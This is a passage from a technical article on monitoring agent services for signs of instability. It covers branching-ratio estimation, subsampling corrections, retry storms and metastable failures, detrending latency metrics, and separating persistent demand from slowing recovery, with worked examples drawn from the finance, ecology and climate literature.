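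A rough calculation shows how serious the problem is for a large service. A formula in the paper by Hardiman and colleagues implies that, if messages are counted in windows much longer than the relaxation time,

variance of the count/mean of the count = 1/(1 − n)²

When messages are independent and arrive at a steady rate, n is 0 and the ratio is 1. Suppose the messages are still independent, so none triggers another, but demand varies between ten-minute windows with a standard deviation of 10%. At 10 messages a second, the ratio is 61 and the formula gives n = 0.87. At 1,000 messages a second, the ratio is about 6,000 and the formula gives n = 0.99. Chance fluctuations grow with the square root of traffic, but the variation in demand grows in proportion to traffic, so the formula wrongly attributes a larger share of the variation to triggering as traffic grows. Growth in traffic alone can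 therefore look like an approach to the critical point.

According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud later obtained values near 1 with a method that assumes no particular shape for the memory. A more flexible memory does not help if the error is assuming steady outside activity. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) traces spurious long memory to trends, shocks and shifts that analysts have not treated properly. *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley, 2020) allows for such changes in data on share-index futures and the euro-dollar exchange rate. Its estimate was usually far from 1 and depended little on the length of the window. The journal version also rejects a critical value at scales of months,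 using a model of event counts instead of event times.

The dispute began because short and long windows gave different answers, so the agreement between them is good evidence against criticality. But Sornette is an author of all the papers arguing against criticality. The correction can also go too far. Filimonov and Sornette themselves note that if an analyst lets the assumed outside activity follow total activity closely, the method attributes nearly everything to outside causes and n falls towards 0. An estimate made from event times alone therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly outside activity can change. Market analysts cannot measure outside news directly, but operators of agent services can at least count new tasks and new user sessions, and an estimate of n that ignores those counts deserves little trust.

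### When only part of the traffic is visible

Many operators store only a sample of their messages, and none sees the whole ecosystem. These gaps bias the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too low.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because they can record only a few of the many cells in a brain. Wilting and Priesemann dealt with it in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2016). They model activity in steps, where each active unit activates n others on average in the next step. If an observer sees all the activity, n is the slope of a straight line that predicts the activity in each step from that in the step before. If the observer sees only a sample, the randomness of the sample weakens the relation and the slope comes out too small. The error is the same factor b at every time lag, however:

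slope at a lag of k steps = b·nᵏ

Comparing the slopes for several lags therefore gives n, because b scales every slope equally and leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose n = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The slopes for lags of one, two and three steps are then 0.27, 0.243 and 0.219. Dividing each slope by the one before gives the correct n of 0.9, whereas the first slope alone would give 0.27. In simulations with 10,000 units, this estimator recovered the right value from observations of 10 units, and even of one. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) reports a similar result for a process spreading on a random network.

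The error also affects lag-1 autocorrelation as a proxy for slow recovery, because in steady conditions it equals the slope at one step. The usual conversion turns an autocorrelation of 0.27 into a relaxation time of less than one step, but the true relaxation time at n = 0.9 is 9.5 steps. An operator who starts storing fewer messages would see the autocorrelation fall and might conclude that recovery had improved. The error does not affect the rate at which autocorrelation declines over several lags.

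This estimator also assumes steady outside input and, according to *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020), gives wrong values without it. For repeated trials whose average activity differs, the paper recommends subtracting each trial's average, calculating the slopes for each trial, and then averaging the slopes. An operator could treat each hour as a trial, so that the difference between a busy hour and a quiet one no longer looks like persistence. Changes in demand within the hour would still distort the result.

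### Retry storms

In all these models n stays the same whether the system is calm or disturbed, but retries can change n. Agents don't retry while answers arrive in time, but once waits exceed their timeout, the time after which they give up and ask again, nearly every request can trigger another. A large enough burst can therefore raise n by itself, and the retries may then keep the service overloaded after the burst has ended. This is called a retry storm, and it is the best-known kind of metastable failure.

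According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Bronson and colleagues introduced the term "metastable failure" in 2021, and Huang and colleagues published a study of industry incidents a year later. The classification from that study has four classes, because the initial shock can either add load or reduce capacity, and so can the effect that sustains the failure.

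Farahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate a retry storm with a small simulation. In each time step, clients send 30 new requests, and a server can process up to 35 in order of arrival. The client sends another copy of a request for every four steps it goes unanswered. In normal operation, the server answers every request immediately and has capacity for five more per step.

If a burst leaves 100 requests waiting, a new request waits about three steps. That is less than the timeout, so no agent retries. The queue shrinks by five per step and is empty after 20 steps.

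If the burst leaves 200 requests waiting, the server answers 140 of them in the next four steps, and the clients send the other 60 again. The server's spare capacity shortens the queue by only 20 in that time, and the 60 copies bring it to 240. Every new request now waits longer than four steps, so clients send a copy of each. From then on, 60 requests arrive per step, 30 new and 30 repeated, and the queue grows by 25 per step. When waits exceed eight steps, the clients send a third copy. The server spends more and more of its time on copies of requests it has already answered.

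In the simulation, a small shock caused only a brief disruption. After a larger one, unanswered requests piled up without limit and useful work collapsed, even though clients had long since returned to 30 new requests per step. The dividing line between these outcomes is at about 140 waiting requests, because the server needs four steps to process that many.

Total traffic of a/(1 − n) exceeds the capacity c when n exceeds 1 − ρ, where ρ = a/c. In this example the server is 86% utilised, so it becomes overloaded once n exceeds 0.14, well below the critical value of 1. A service with ρ = 0.5 can tolerate n up to 0.5. If agents normally cause much follow-up traffic, they have already used part of this allowance before any retry occurs.

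### Normal recovery before a failure

Recovery from small disturbances may not reveal where the dividing line is. Suppose developers shorten the timeout in this example from four steps to two. The dividing line falls from about 140 waiting requests to about 70, but a burst that leaves 30 requests waiting still clears in 6 steps. An operator who times recovery after every small burst would see no change, even though a burst half as large as before can now bring the service down.

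Recovery can also slow while the dividing line stays the same. If clients send 33 new requests per step instead of 30, the server can clear only two extra requests per step, and the same small burst takes 15 steps to clear instead of 6. The dividing line remains at about 140 waiting requests because it depends on the server's speed and the timeout. The service is still in more danger, because it can tolerate fewer retries and a queue that shrinks slowly is more likely to meet the next burst. The slower recovery is therefore a valid warning about spare capacity, but it gives no information about the timeout.

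Critical slowing down cannot be expected here because small deviations produce no retries, so the pull back to normal does not weaken as the dividing line moves closer. The system recovers from small deviations at the same speed even as the largest shock it can absorb shrinks. Normal recovery from routine deployments therefore doesn't show that the service would recover from a larger shock.

Such a failure can happen without retries, as shown by an incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues reconstruct from an internal report. A gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users ran a program that kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly signaled that it was still working. When a signal failed to arrive, the program put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. This works well after a few crashes, but in the incident, enough servers crashed to overload the rest,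 which then missed their signals too. The program put them to sleep at once, but replacements took longer to wake, so the load on the remaining servers rose further. When the replacements started, they became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. In the Sentry outage, the company's own safety mechanism similarly removed working capacity. A branching ratio for messages would have missed both failures.

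According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, such failures arise when each part of a system disturbs the next while trying to restore itself, and the disturbances form a loop. They prove that in their model no metastable failure can occur without such a loop. A system with a loop can still recover if it performs the helpful actions first. On the gaming platform, for example, the program could have waited to put servers to sleep until their replacements were awake. The researchers prove that a program redesigned in this way recovers under simplifying assumptions such as reliable messages, but they do not report a trial in production.

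For retry storms they recommend that clients wait longer before each retry, or that the server keep retries in a separate queue and process first attempts before them. Limiting the number of retries does not by itself rule out the failure. Both remedies are harder to apply in an agent ecosystem. The agents belong to different parties, so one developer cannot make the others wait. An agent may also rephrase a failed request or send it through another tool, and then the server cannot recognise it as a retry. The operator will then count it as new outside demand and underestimate n.

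### Finding the dividing line in advance

If small disturbances do not reveal the dividing line, an operator has to calculate it or test for it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for this, developed partly at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the paper's example, a server that can process 10 requests a second receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds and then retry, up to five times. The first tool, a simplified mathematical model, shows which way the system will probably move from each combination of queue length and number of requests waiting to be retried. The queue tends to empty if it holds fewer than about 40 requests, but tends to stay long if it holds more than that and at least 30 others are waiting to be retried. The server would normally be only half utilised, so low utilisation does not rule out a lasting failure.

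They then simulated a ten-minute burst of 15 requests a second. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the service had still not recovered half an hour after the burst, but when it could hold only 35, the service recovered. The server takes 3.5 seconds to process 35 requests, so it would normally answer an accepted request before the client's 5-second timeout. With 150 in the queue, the wait is 15 seconds, and the server works mostly on requests that clients have already sent again. The longer queue does refuse fewer requests during the burst.

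The mathematical model takes seconds to analyse, so engineers can try thousands of settings. It is least accurate when retries multiply, because it replaces individual timers with averages. Isaacs and colleagues therefore check its predictions in a detailed simulation, then on real infrastructure running an imitation of the service. In their example, the imitation got stuck as predicted, but the share of retries in its traffic after the burst was 20% higher than in the simulation, which they had not yet explained. The last step is a stress test of the actual service, without which they consider the other results of little practical value.

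An operator can run such a test on its own service, but it has to make assumptions about how other parties' agents will retry. It can check some of these assumptions during ordinary incidents by recording how long each agent waits before retrying. If the shortest common timeout is 5 seconds and the longest wait for a response after a routine deployment has risen from 2 seconds to 4, the margin between them has shrunk from 3 seconds to 1, even if the queue still clears as quickly as before.

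## Removing growth and daily cycles from a metric

The formulas that relate λ to variance and autocorrelation assume a constant baseline, but the baselines of agent services grow and follow daily and weekly cycles. If an analyst leaves this growth and these cycles in the data, they count as slow deviations from the baseline, and a service that recovers quickly appears to recover slowly.

### How growth imitates slow recovery

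Suppose an operator reads a service's latency once a minute. Latency fluctuates around its baseline with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, and λ stays at 0.2 per minute, so AC1 is 0.82 and the relaxation time is 5 minutes. Now let the baseline rise in a straight line by R seconds during the period of analysis. The rise adds R²/12 to the variance of 0.01. Because the baseline hardly changes from one minute to the next, this extra variance has an autocorrelation close to 1:

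measured AC1 ≈ (0.82 × 0.01 + R²/12)/(0.01 + R²/12)

| Rise in baseline | Measured standard deviation | Measured AC1 | Implied relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 s | 0.82 | 5 min |
| 0.2 s | 0.12 s | 0.86 | 7 min |
| 0.4 s | 0.15 s | 0.92 | 12 min |
| 0.8 s | 0.25 s | 0.97 | 34 min |

Steady growth produces the same error in every period, so comparisons between periods may still be valid. But if growth accelerates, successive weeks of one service could look like the rows of the table. Variance and autocorrelation would rise together, as they do in critical slowing down, even though recovery had not changed.

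Daily cycles have a larger effect. If the baseline swings 0.5 seconds above and below its average each day, the implied relaxation time is 74 minutes. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* warns that trends and seasonal cycles can cause such false signals.

### The usual remedies

Taking the logarithm of a metric turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is easier to remove. It also turns absolute deviations into relative ones. If a deviation decays at rate λ while the baseline grows at rate g, the relative deviation decays at λ + g. For a service that doubles every month, g is about 0.000016 per minute, so the difference is negligible. Logarithms suit metrics whose fluctuations grow in proportion to their level. If latency doubles but still fluctuates by 0.1 seconds, the variance of its logarithm falls to a quarter, which looks like faster recovery. Logarithms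 also fail for metrics that can be zero, such as error counts.

An analyst can estimate the baseline at each moment by averaging the readings around it, then subtract this moving average to get the remainder. Kernel smoothing works the same way but gives more weight to readings closer in time. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* compares methods on COVID-19 data from Luxembourg, using a bandwidth of seven days because testing followed a weekly routine. The remainders from kernel smoothing and a moving average had a correlation of 0.95. The remainders from ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts each value from earlier ones, had a correlation of 0.23 with the others, so conclusions about recovery could depend on the method.

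Live monitoring can use only past readings, as in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. An average over the past hour therefore estimates the baseline of about half an hour ago. This lag causes a constant, harmless error during steady growth, but during a daily cycle the error varies and leaves part of the cycle in the data.

Seasonal decomposition compares each reading with the usual value for that time of the day or week. The simplest version subtracts the average reading for the same minute of the week over the previous four weeks. A common alternative, STL, uses local regressions to split a metric into a trend, a cycle that can slowly change shape, and a remainder. Old incidents can distort the usual value. If an outage added 8 seconds to latency last Tuesday at 10:00, the four-week average for that minute is 2 seconds too high, and normal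 latency this Tuesday appears 2 seconds too low. Using the median instead of the average largely avoids this.

Differencing subtracts an earlier reading from the current one. Subtracting the immediately preceding reading removes a linear trend but also most of the information about recovery. In the linear recovery model, the autocorrelation of the differences is −(1 − AC1)/2. When λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per minute, this changes only from −0.09 to −0.05, and the variance of the differences rises by 5%, whereas the variance of the original readings doubles. Subtracting the reading from the same time on the previous day is safer. If the relaxation time is much shorter than a day, the two readings' deviations from their expected values are unrelated, so the subtraction doubles the variance but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Each incident also appears twice in the differenced series, the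 second time a day later and with its sign reversed.

An analyst can also subtract the average of several similar systems running in parallel. Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues (2019), in *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination*, simulated a disease that gradually died out among 20,000 people. In theory, the variance of the number of infected people should have risen before the disease died out. It fell when the researchers subtracted a moving average, but rose as expected when they instead subtracted the average of just four simulations. An operator could similarly subtract the average latency of four regions that run the same software and serve similar agents. This would remove growth and cycles common to all four, but also disturbances that hit them together, such as a fault at a shared model provider.

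Adding capacity or releasing a model can shift the baseline abruptly. Suppose new servers cut latency from 2.0 to 1.6 seconds. A centred 60-minute moving average turns this step into a ramp. Subtracting the average leaves a remainder that climbs to +0.2 seconds just before the change, drops to −0.2 and takes half an hour to return to zero, which looks like slow recovery from a disturbance. Analysts should therefore detrend the periods before and after the change separately. Operators can find the time of the change in deployment logs, whereas ecologists often have to infer such breaks from the data.

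### Choosing the window

A moving average that is too short follows the slow deviations and removes them along with the baseline. If it is too long, it leaves growth and cycles in the data. The table shows the relaxation time calculated from AC1 after applying centred moving averages of different widths to the latency in the first example. The true value is always 5 minutes.

| Width of moving average | Width in relaxation times | Estimate with constant baseline | Estimate with daily swing of ±0.5 s |
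|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 2 | 1.3 min | 1.3 min |
| 50 min | 10 | 3.8 min | 3.8 min |
| 100 min | 20 | 4.4 min | 4.4 min |
| 250 min | 50 | 4.8 min | 4.9 min |
| 500 min | 100 | 4.9 min | 7.3 min |
| 1 day | 288 | 5.0 min | 74 min |

A reasonable rule from these figures is to use a width of 20 to 50 relaxation times, but no more than about a sixth of the shortest cycle. For a kernel with Gaussian (bell-shaped) weights, the equivalent bandwidth is about 6 to 14 relaxation times. The exact limits depend on how large the cycle is compared with the fluctuations. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, give the general condition:

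drift rate of the baseline ≪ 1/bandwidth ≪ λ

Sometimes no moving-average width satisfies both limits. A service with a relaxation time of 30 minutes needs a moving average of at least 10 hours, but a daily cycle limits the width to about 4 hours. The analyst then has to model the cycle explicitly.

Detrending with a fixed window also understates any slowing of recovery. If the relaxation time in the example rises from 5 to 20 minutes, the estimate after detrending with a 100-minute moving average rises only from 4.4 to 11.6 minutes. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) notes that detrending within each window lowers the estimated autocorrelation, so forecasts based on that estimate place a tipping point too late.

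After detrending, the analyst calculates variance and autocorrelation over another, usually longer, window. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) advises making it long enough to capture the system's dynamics but short enough to leave a series of estimates that could show a trend. In the linear recovery model, the relative error of λ is about √(2/(λT)) for a window of length T. A window of 50 relaxation times gives an error of 20%, and one of 200 gives 10%. If the relaxation time is 5 minutes, the longer window lasts about 17 hours. In the simulations in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), detecting a rise in autocorrelation required a longer window than detecting a rise in variance. Engineers who know a system's equations can calculate the window in advance. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) used a window of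 15.7 seconds, based on the slowest natural motion of a machine. Operators of agent services have to start with a rough estimate, based for example on how long latency took to settle after a deployment, and refine it.

They can test their choice of window by repeating the analysis with windows half and twice as long. The estimate should barely change within a suitable range, as it does between 100 and 250 minutes in the table. The estimate in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* failed this test. When the researchers increased the bandwidth from 30 to 240 minutes, the median relaxation time rose from 19 to 113 minutes. Relaxation times calculated from readings 1 minute apart also differed from those calculated from readings 20 minutes apart, so a single exponential decay did not describe the data. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret the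 relaxation time as a property of the road surface.

The choice of window can even change the direction of a trend. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) varied both windows for six climate records and simulations. In a Greenland ice core with only 132 data points, autocorrelation rose before an abrupt warming with some settings and fell with others. In the most complex simulation, where ocean circulation was known to be heading for collapse, autocorrelation rose only if the bandwidth exceeded about a tenth of the record. With narrower bandwidths, fast fluctuations from the atmosphere dominated. Averaging the data in five-year blocks made the rise much less dependent on the settings.

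A stable result could still mean that the method is insensitive. The road-icing researchers therefore tested their method on artificial data with known slowing. When AC1 rose by 0.045 over 12 hours, the method was moderately good at distinguishing these series from series without slowing, but when AC1 rose by 0.01 it was hardly better than chance. An operator can run the same test on simulated latencies to find out how large a loss of recovery would go unnoticed.

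### Estimating the baseline and recovery together

Smith, Morr, Schötz and Boers avoid a separate detrending step in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*. They add a moving baseline to the linear recovery model:

dx/dt = db/dt − λ(x − b) + noise

For a reading xᵢ at time tᵢ, let Δxᵢ be the change until the next reading and Δtᵢ the time between them. Then, approximately,

Δxᵢ/Δtᵢ = −λxᵢ + m(tᵢ) + error, where m(t) = λb(t) + db/dt

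Because m depends only on time, ordinary linear regression can estimate it together with λ. If the baseline is a straight line, b = p + qt, then m is also a straight line, λqt + (λp + q). If the baseline follows a cycle, sine and cosine terms of the same period describe m, because the derivative of a sine is a cosine. The coefficient on x measures how much faster the metric falls when it is one unit higher at the same point in the trend and cycle, which is the definition of λ.

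The coefficient describes change over a finite step, so the analyst has to convert it. If the regression gives a coefficient of −λ′, then

λ = −ln(1 − λ′Δt)/Δt

If the true λ is 0.2 per minute, λ′ is 0.181 with readings one minute apart and 0.126 with readings five minutes apart. Without the conversion, the second value would imply a relaxation time of 7.9 minutes instead of 5. The conversion also matters when sampling intervals change. In a Greenland ice core with unevenly spaced readings, λ appeared to fall before abrupt climate shifts in uncorrected estimates, but not consistently in corrected ones. An operator who stores older metrics at a coarser resolution could make the same mistake.

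For a service metric with daily and weekly cycles, the regression is

Δxᵢ/Δtᵢ = −λxᵢ + β₀ + β₁tᵢ + Σₖ[Aₖ sin(2πktᵢ/D) + Bₖ cos(2πktᵢ/D)] + Σⱼ[Cⱼ sin(2πjtᵢ/W) + Eⱼ cos(2πjtᵢ/W)] + γSᵢ + error

D is one day and W is seven days. The term β₁t represents linear growth, and S is 0 before a capacity addition or model release and 1 afterwards. Smith and colleagues use at least two pairs of sine and cosine terms per cycle, so that the fitted cycle can rise faster than it falls. The weekly terms should stop at j = 6, since j = 7 repeats the first daily term. If weekends have a different daily pattern, they need their own daily terms. The data must cover at least one full week, and preferably several.

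The method handles gaps in service data without filling them in. It also yields a standard error for λ that includes uncertainty about the baseline. If the 95% confidence interval includes zero, the data do not rule out that the system has become unstable.

Smith and colleagues compared methods by simulating a system approaching a tipping point, with and without a yearly cycle. Their regression on the seasonal data gave nearly the same λ as an analysis of the version without a cycle. The estimates were substantially biased when they instead used STL, subtracted long-term monthly averages, or fitted a cycle and then subtracted a five-year moving average. These methods can treat part of the system's own slow movement as part of the cycle and remove both. But the simulation favoured the regression because the yearly force on the system was an exact cosine, as the regression assumes, whereas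 daily use of an agent service is less regular.

An analyst can also estimate λ in two steps. The first step uses ordinary least squares to remove the same trend and cycle terms from both x and its rate of change. The second step regresses what remains of the rate of change on what remains of x. By a standard theorem, this gives the same λ as estimating everything at once. The bias arises when the analyst removes the baseline by a different method, such as STL.

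The regression assumes that λ and the strength of the noise stay constant within the period analysed, and that the baseline has roughly the chosen shape. When Smith and colleagues applied it to a surging glacier, they found that λ can fall simply because the regression leaves out an accelerating trend, so they added a quadratic term to absorb the trend. An analyst of a fast-growing service may also need this term, or a logarithm.

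Measurement error must also be small compared with the system's real fluctuations, because it looks like a fluctuation that disappears by the next reading, which makes recovery seem faster. If the error adds 10% to the variance in the latency example, the estimated relaxation time falls from 5 to 3.4 minutes. The error is large when a one-minute average covers only a few requests. It shrinks as traffic grows, so the estimate can rise towards 5 minutes although recovery has not changed. Growth can therefore look like slowing recovery even after perfect detrending. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the same number of randomly chosen requests in every minute.

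### A test on honey-bee hives

Indicators based on detrended data can still fail to predict anything. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. All five hives treated against parasitic mites survived, while four of the other five, which were infested, collapsed.

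The researchers removed slow trends with local regression. In the 20-minute data, they also subtracted the temperature at the same time the previous day. They then measured how consistently each indicator rose, using only data available up to that point. They scored how well this separated collapsing hives from surviving ones by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random guess and 1 for perfect separation.

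| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in healthy hives. The mean did slightly better but still had high error rates. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that best separated the hives and required the signal to last five days. With daily averages, the alarm missed two of the five infested hives and went off in all five treated ones. With 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten hives.

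Ten hives are too few for precise scores. Temperature is an indirect measure of a colony's strength because bees keep it near 35 °C in summer, and latency in an autoscaled service has a similar weakness. The detrending may also have contributed to the false alarms. The local regression used half of the data collected so far, so its window grew from about two weeks to about two months. A longer window leaves more slow variation in the data, which can raise variance and autocorrelation in every hive. In the 20-minute data, some abrupt changes in the indicators coincided with work on the sensors.

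More frequent readings cannot replace a longer record. In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations of a bee colony approaching collapse, one year of data gave no lasting significant signal at any sampling rate, and even frequent sampling needed about 1,600 days to give one. If a service recovers from disturbances in minutes, days of data cover as many recovery times, so its operators can collect enough data much sooner, provided that conditions stay steady for that long.

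### What detrending leaves in

Detrending removes a moving baseline but not a change in the noise, such as one caused by burstier or more persistent demand.

Removing the daily cycle from latency also leaves the slowing caused by higher utilisation. In the earlier queueing example, the relaxation time was 0.12 seconds at night and 0.9 seconds by day. A regression over a whole week that assumes a constant λ mixes night and day into a single estimate, which can change from one week to the next just because the service spends more hours under heavy load.

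## When demand becomes burstier or more persistent

Demand for an agent service fluctuates even after an analyst has removed growth and daily cycles. These fluctuations are a large part of the noise in the linear recovery model, and the usual proxies for recovery are reliable only if the noise's statistical properties stay the same. Larger bursts of demand raise the variance of latency, and longer bursts raise both its variance and its autocorrelation, as slower recovery would.

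### Larger bursts

If the noise is white, larger bursts raise variance but leave autocorrelation unchanged, whereas slower recovery raises both.

Shrinking bursts can hide slower recovery. In *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) simulated a system approaching a tipping point while the noise strength σ fell from 0.2 to 0.06. This cut σ² to 9% of its initial value, and variance tended to fall while autocorrelation rose. An analyst who waited for both to rise would have missed the warning. The researchers avoided this by estimating the noise separately from the pull back toward the baseline. Among readings close to a given value, the average change to the next reading measures the pull, and the average squared change measures the noise. The slope of the pull at the baseline is −λ. Their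 method assumes white noise and needs frequent readings.

The shape of a rise in variance may also help show its cause. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) tested a method on 100 simulated runs in which variance rose linearly with no tipping point ahead, and the method raised no alarms. But burstiness in real demand may not grow linearly. When the noise was correlated over time, the method still detected real tipping points but estimated their position poorly.

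The burstiness of demand for language-model services can change within days. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. It measured burstiness as the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean (the coefficient of variation), which is 1 for random arrivals and higher for bursty ones. Requests to one large general-purpose model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday. Requests to a role-playing model, which people typically use through chatbots, were not bursty on the day studied. A few large clients caused most of the bursts, so a change in one customer's software could alter the variance of a whole service's latency. *FineServe* (2026) finds that burstiness also differs systematically between types and sizes of model, so the noise may change when the mix of models changes.

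The coefficient of variation does not show how long bursts last. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied a year of traffic, covering 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, and found that successive gaps between requests to the same model were often correlated. Arrivals correlated in this way are not white noise, so autocorrelation no longer separates burstier demand from slower recovery.

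### Longer bursts

Morr and Boers model persistent demand with a second equation:

dx/dt = −λx + κu

du/dt = −θu + white noise

Here x is the deviation of latency from its baseline, u is the deviation of demand, and κ is the strength of the effect of demand on latency. A burst of demand fades at the rate θ, so it lasts for about 1/θ. Physicists call such noise "red" because slow fluctuations dominate it. When θ is very large, the noise is practically white again. The two proxies become

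variance of x = κ²/(2λθ(λ + θ))

autocorrelation of x at lag Δt = (λ exp(−θΔt) − θ exp(−λΔt))/(λ − θ)

If the two rates are equal, the autocorrelation is (1 + λΔt) exp(−λΔt).

Swapping λ and θ does not change the result of either formula, because random shocks pass through two stages of smoothing, in demand and in the service, and the order of the stages does not matter. The table shows the consequences for readings one minute apart, with κ constant.

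| | λ per minute | θ per minute | Variance relative to start | AC1 | True relaxation time | Relaxation time implied by AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 1 min | 3.3 min |
| Recovery slows | 0.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 2 min | 5.9 min |
| Bursts last longer | 1 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 1 min | 5.9 min |
| Recovery slows and bursts get shorter | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 2 min | 3.7 min |

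The last column uses the usual conversion for white noise. Its values are wrong from the start because persistence in demand is counted as slow recovery. Slower recovery and longer bursts have identical effects on variance and AC1. In the last row, recovery takes twice as long as at the start, but shorter bursts almost completely hide the slowdown.

The second and third rows have equal variances only because κ is held constant, so halving θ also doubles the variance of demand. If bursts last twice as long but demand varies no more overall, the variance of latency rises by only a third, while AC1 still rises to 0.85. An operator who records demand can therefore distinguish the two cases, but can't tell from latency alone how much demand varied.

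The same ambiguity exists in more complicated systems. Bernuzzi, Kuehn and Morr (2025) show in *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* that changes in noise correlations can cause false or muted warnings in systems that extend over space. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), changes in correlated noise can raise both proxies even in linear systems, which have no tipping points.

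Persistent noise causes less trouble if its properties stay constant. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), such noise changes the size of the warning signals, but they still eventually rise. However, the rise can come too late to be useful. In *Seeking more robust early warning signals for climate tipping points* (2023), Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues simulated a system approaching a tipping point under very persistent but unchanging noise. Autocorrelation showed no trend, and variance rose only shortly before the transition.

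### Estimating both rates from latency alone

Autocorrelation at several lags contains information about both rates, which AC1 alone cannot separate. With λ = 0.5 and θ = 1 per minute, the autocorrelations at lags of one, two and three minutes are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. A system driven by white noise and with the same AC1 would give 0.85, 0.71 and 0.60.

Morr and Boers use this difference in two estimators. One finds the pair of rates that best fits the autocorrelation at the first three lags, by least squares. The other fits the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variance comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. The spectral estimator requires no choice of lags and is less sensitive to imperfect detrending.

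Neither estimator shows which rate belongs to the service and which to demand. Morr and Boers assume that the noise fades faster than the system recovers, so they take the smaller rate as λ. This assumption is common in climate science, but it may be wrong for agent services. A queue with spare capacity can recover in less than a second, while a burst of new tasks on Zheng and colleagues' platform would raise the request rate for a minute or more because each task leads to a series of requests. The smaller rate would then be the rate at which demand fades, and an operator who took it as λ would mistake a shift to longer agent tasks for a loss of recovery. The operator can avoid this mistake by measuring demand, or by timing one recovery to get a rough value for λ.

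To test the estimators, Morr and Boers drew 5,000 random sets of parameters and simulated two series for each. In one series λ fell to zero, as it does before a saddle-node bifurcation, and in the other λ stayed constant. In both, θ and κ drifted between random values. They then checked how well each indicator's trend over 20 successive windows separated the two kinds of series. When the data ran up to the tipping point, the new estimators separated them almost perfectly, while variance did worst and AC1 only somewhat better. When the data covered only the first 60% of the run, during which λ fell by 37%, every indicator did worse, but the new estimators outperformed variance and AC1 by a much wider margin. Longer records improved the new estimators but hardly helped variance and AC1, because more data cannot correct a wrong assumption about the noise.

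The test conditions favoured the new estimators. The simulated data followed the red-noise model exactly, and the noise always faded at least as fast as the system recovered (λ was at most 0.5 and θ was at least 0.5). The results therefore do not apply to a service whose demand is more persistent than its latency.

Morr and Boers also analysed a climate simulation in which the western Sahara turned from savanna into desert about 6,000 years ago. The variance of vegetation cover rose before the change, which either slower recovery or more persistent rainfall anomalies could have caused. Their estimates of λ fell. To check whether rainfall was responsible, they estimated θ from both the vegetation and the simulated rainfall. The two estimates sometimes differed by a factor of about two, but neither showed a clear trend, so a change in rainfall is an unlikely explanation. An operator can likewise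 compare θ inferred from latency with θ estimated from the request log.

### Dividing by recorded demand

Operators usually log the requests they receive, so they often do not have to infer the character of demand from latency. Clarke and colleagues' ratio-of-spectra method (ROSA) uses such a record. It starts from the equation

dx/dt = −λx + ξ(t)

where ξ is the recorded disturbance, here the deviation of demand from its baseline. A Fourier transform splits both series into waves of different angular frequencies ω, where ω is 2π divided by the period. For each wave,

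(iω + λ)x̃(ω) = ξ̃(ω)

where the tilde marks the transformed series. Taking the squared magnitude of both sides and dividing gives

R(ω) = |x̃(ω)|²/|ξ̃(ω)|² = 1/(ω² + λ²)

The ratio R depends on λ but not on the size or persistence of the bursts. If λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per minute, R rises from 23 to 78 for fluctuations with a period of two hours, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for a period of five minutes. Slow fluctuations in demand therefore contain nearly all the information about recovery.

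An operator would apply the method as follows:

1. Remove growth and regular cycles from latency and demand in the same way.
2. Select a window that is short enough for λ to stay roughly constant but covers many relaxation times.
3. Calculate the power spectrum of each series in the window.
4. Divide the latency spectrum by the demand spectrum.
5. Find the λ for which 1/(ω² + λ²) fits the ratio best.
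6. Move the window forward, repeat, and check whether λ falls.

The formula assumes we know how strongly demand affects latency, but a service's operator seldom knows how many seconds of latency an extra request causes. The curve to fit therefore becomes g²/(ω² + λ²), where g is this unknown strength. The shape of the curve still determines λ, because the ratio falls to half its low-frequency value at ω = λ, whatever the value of g.

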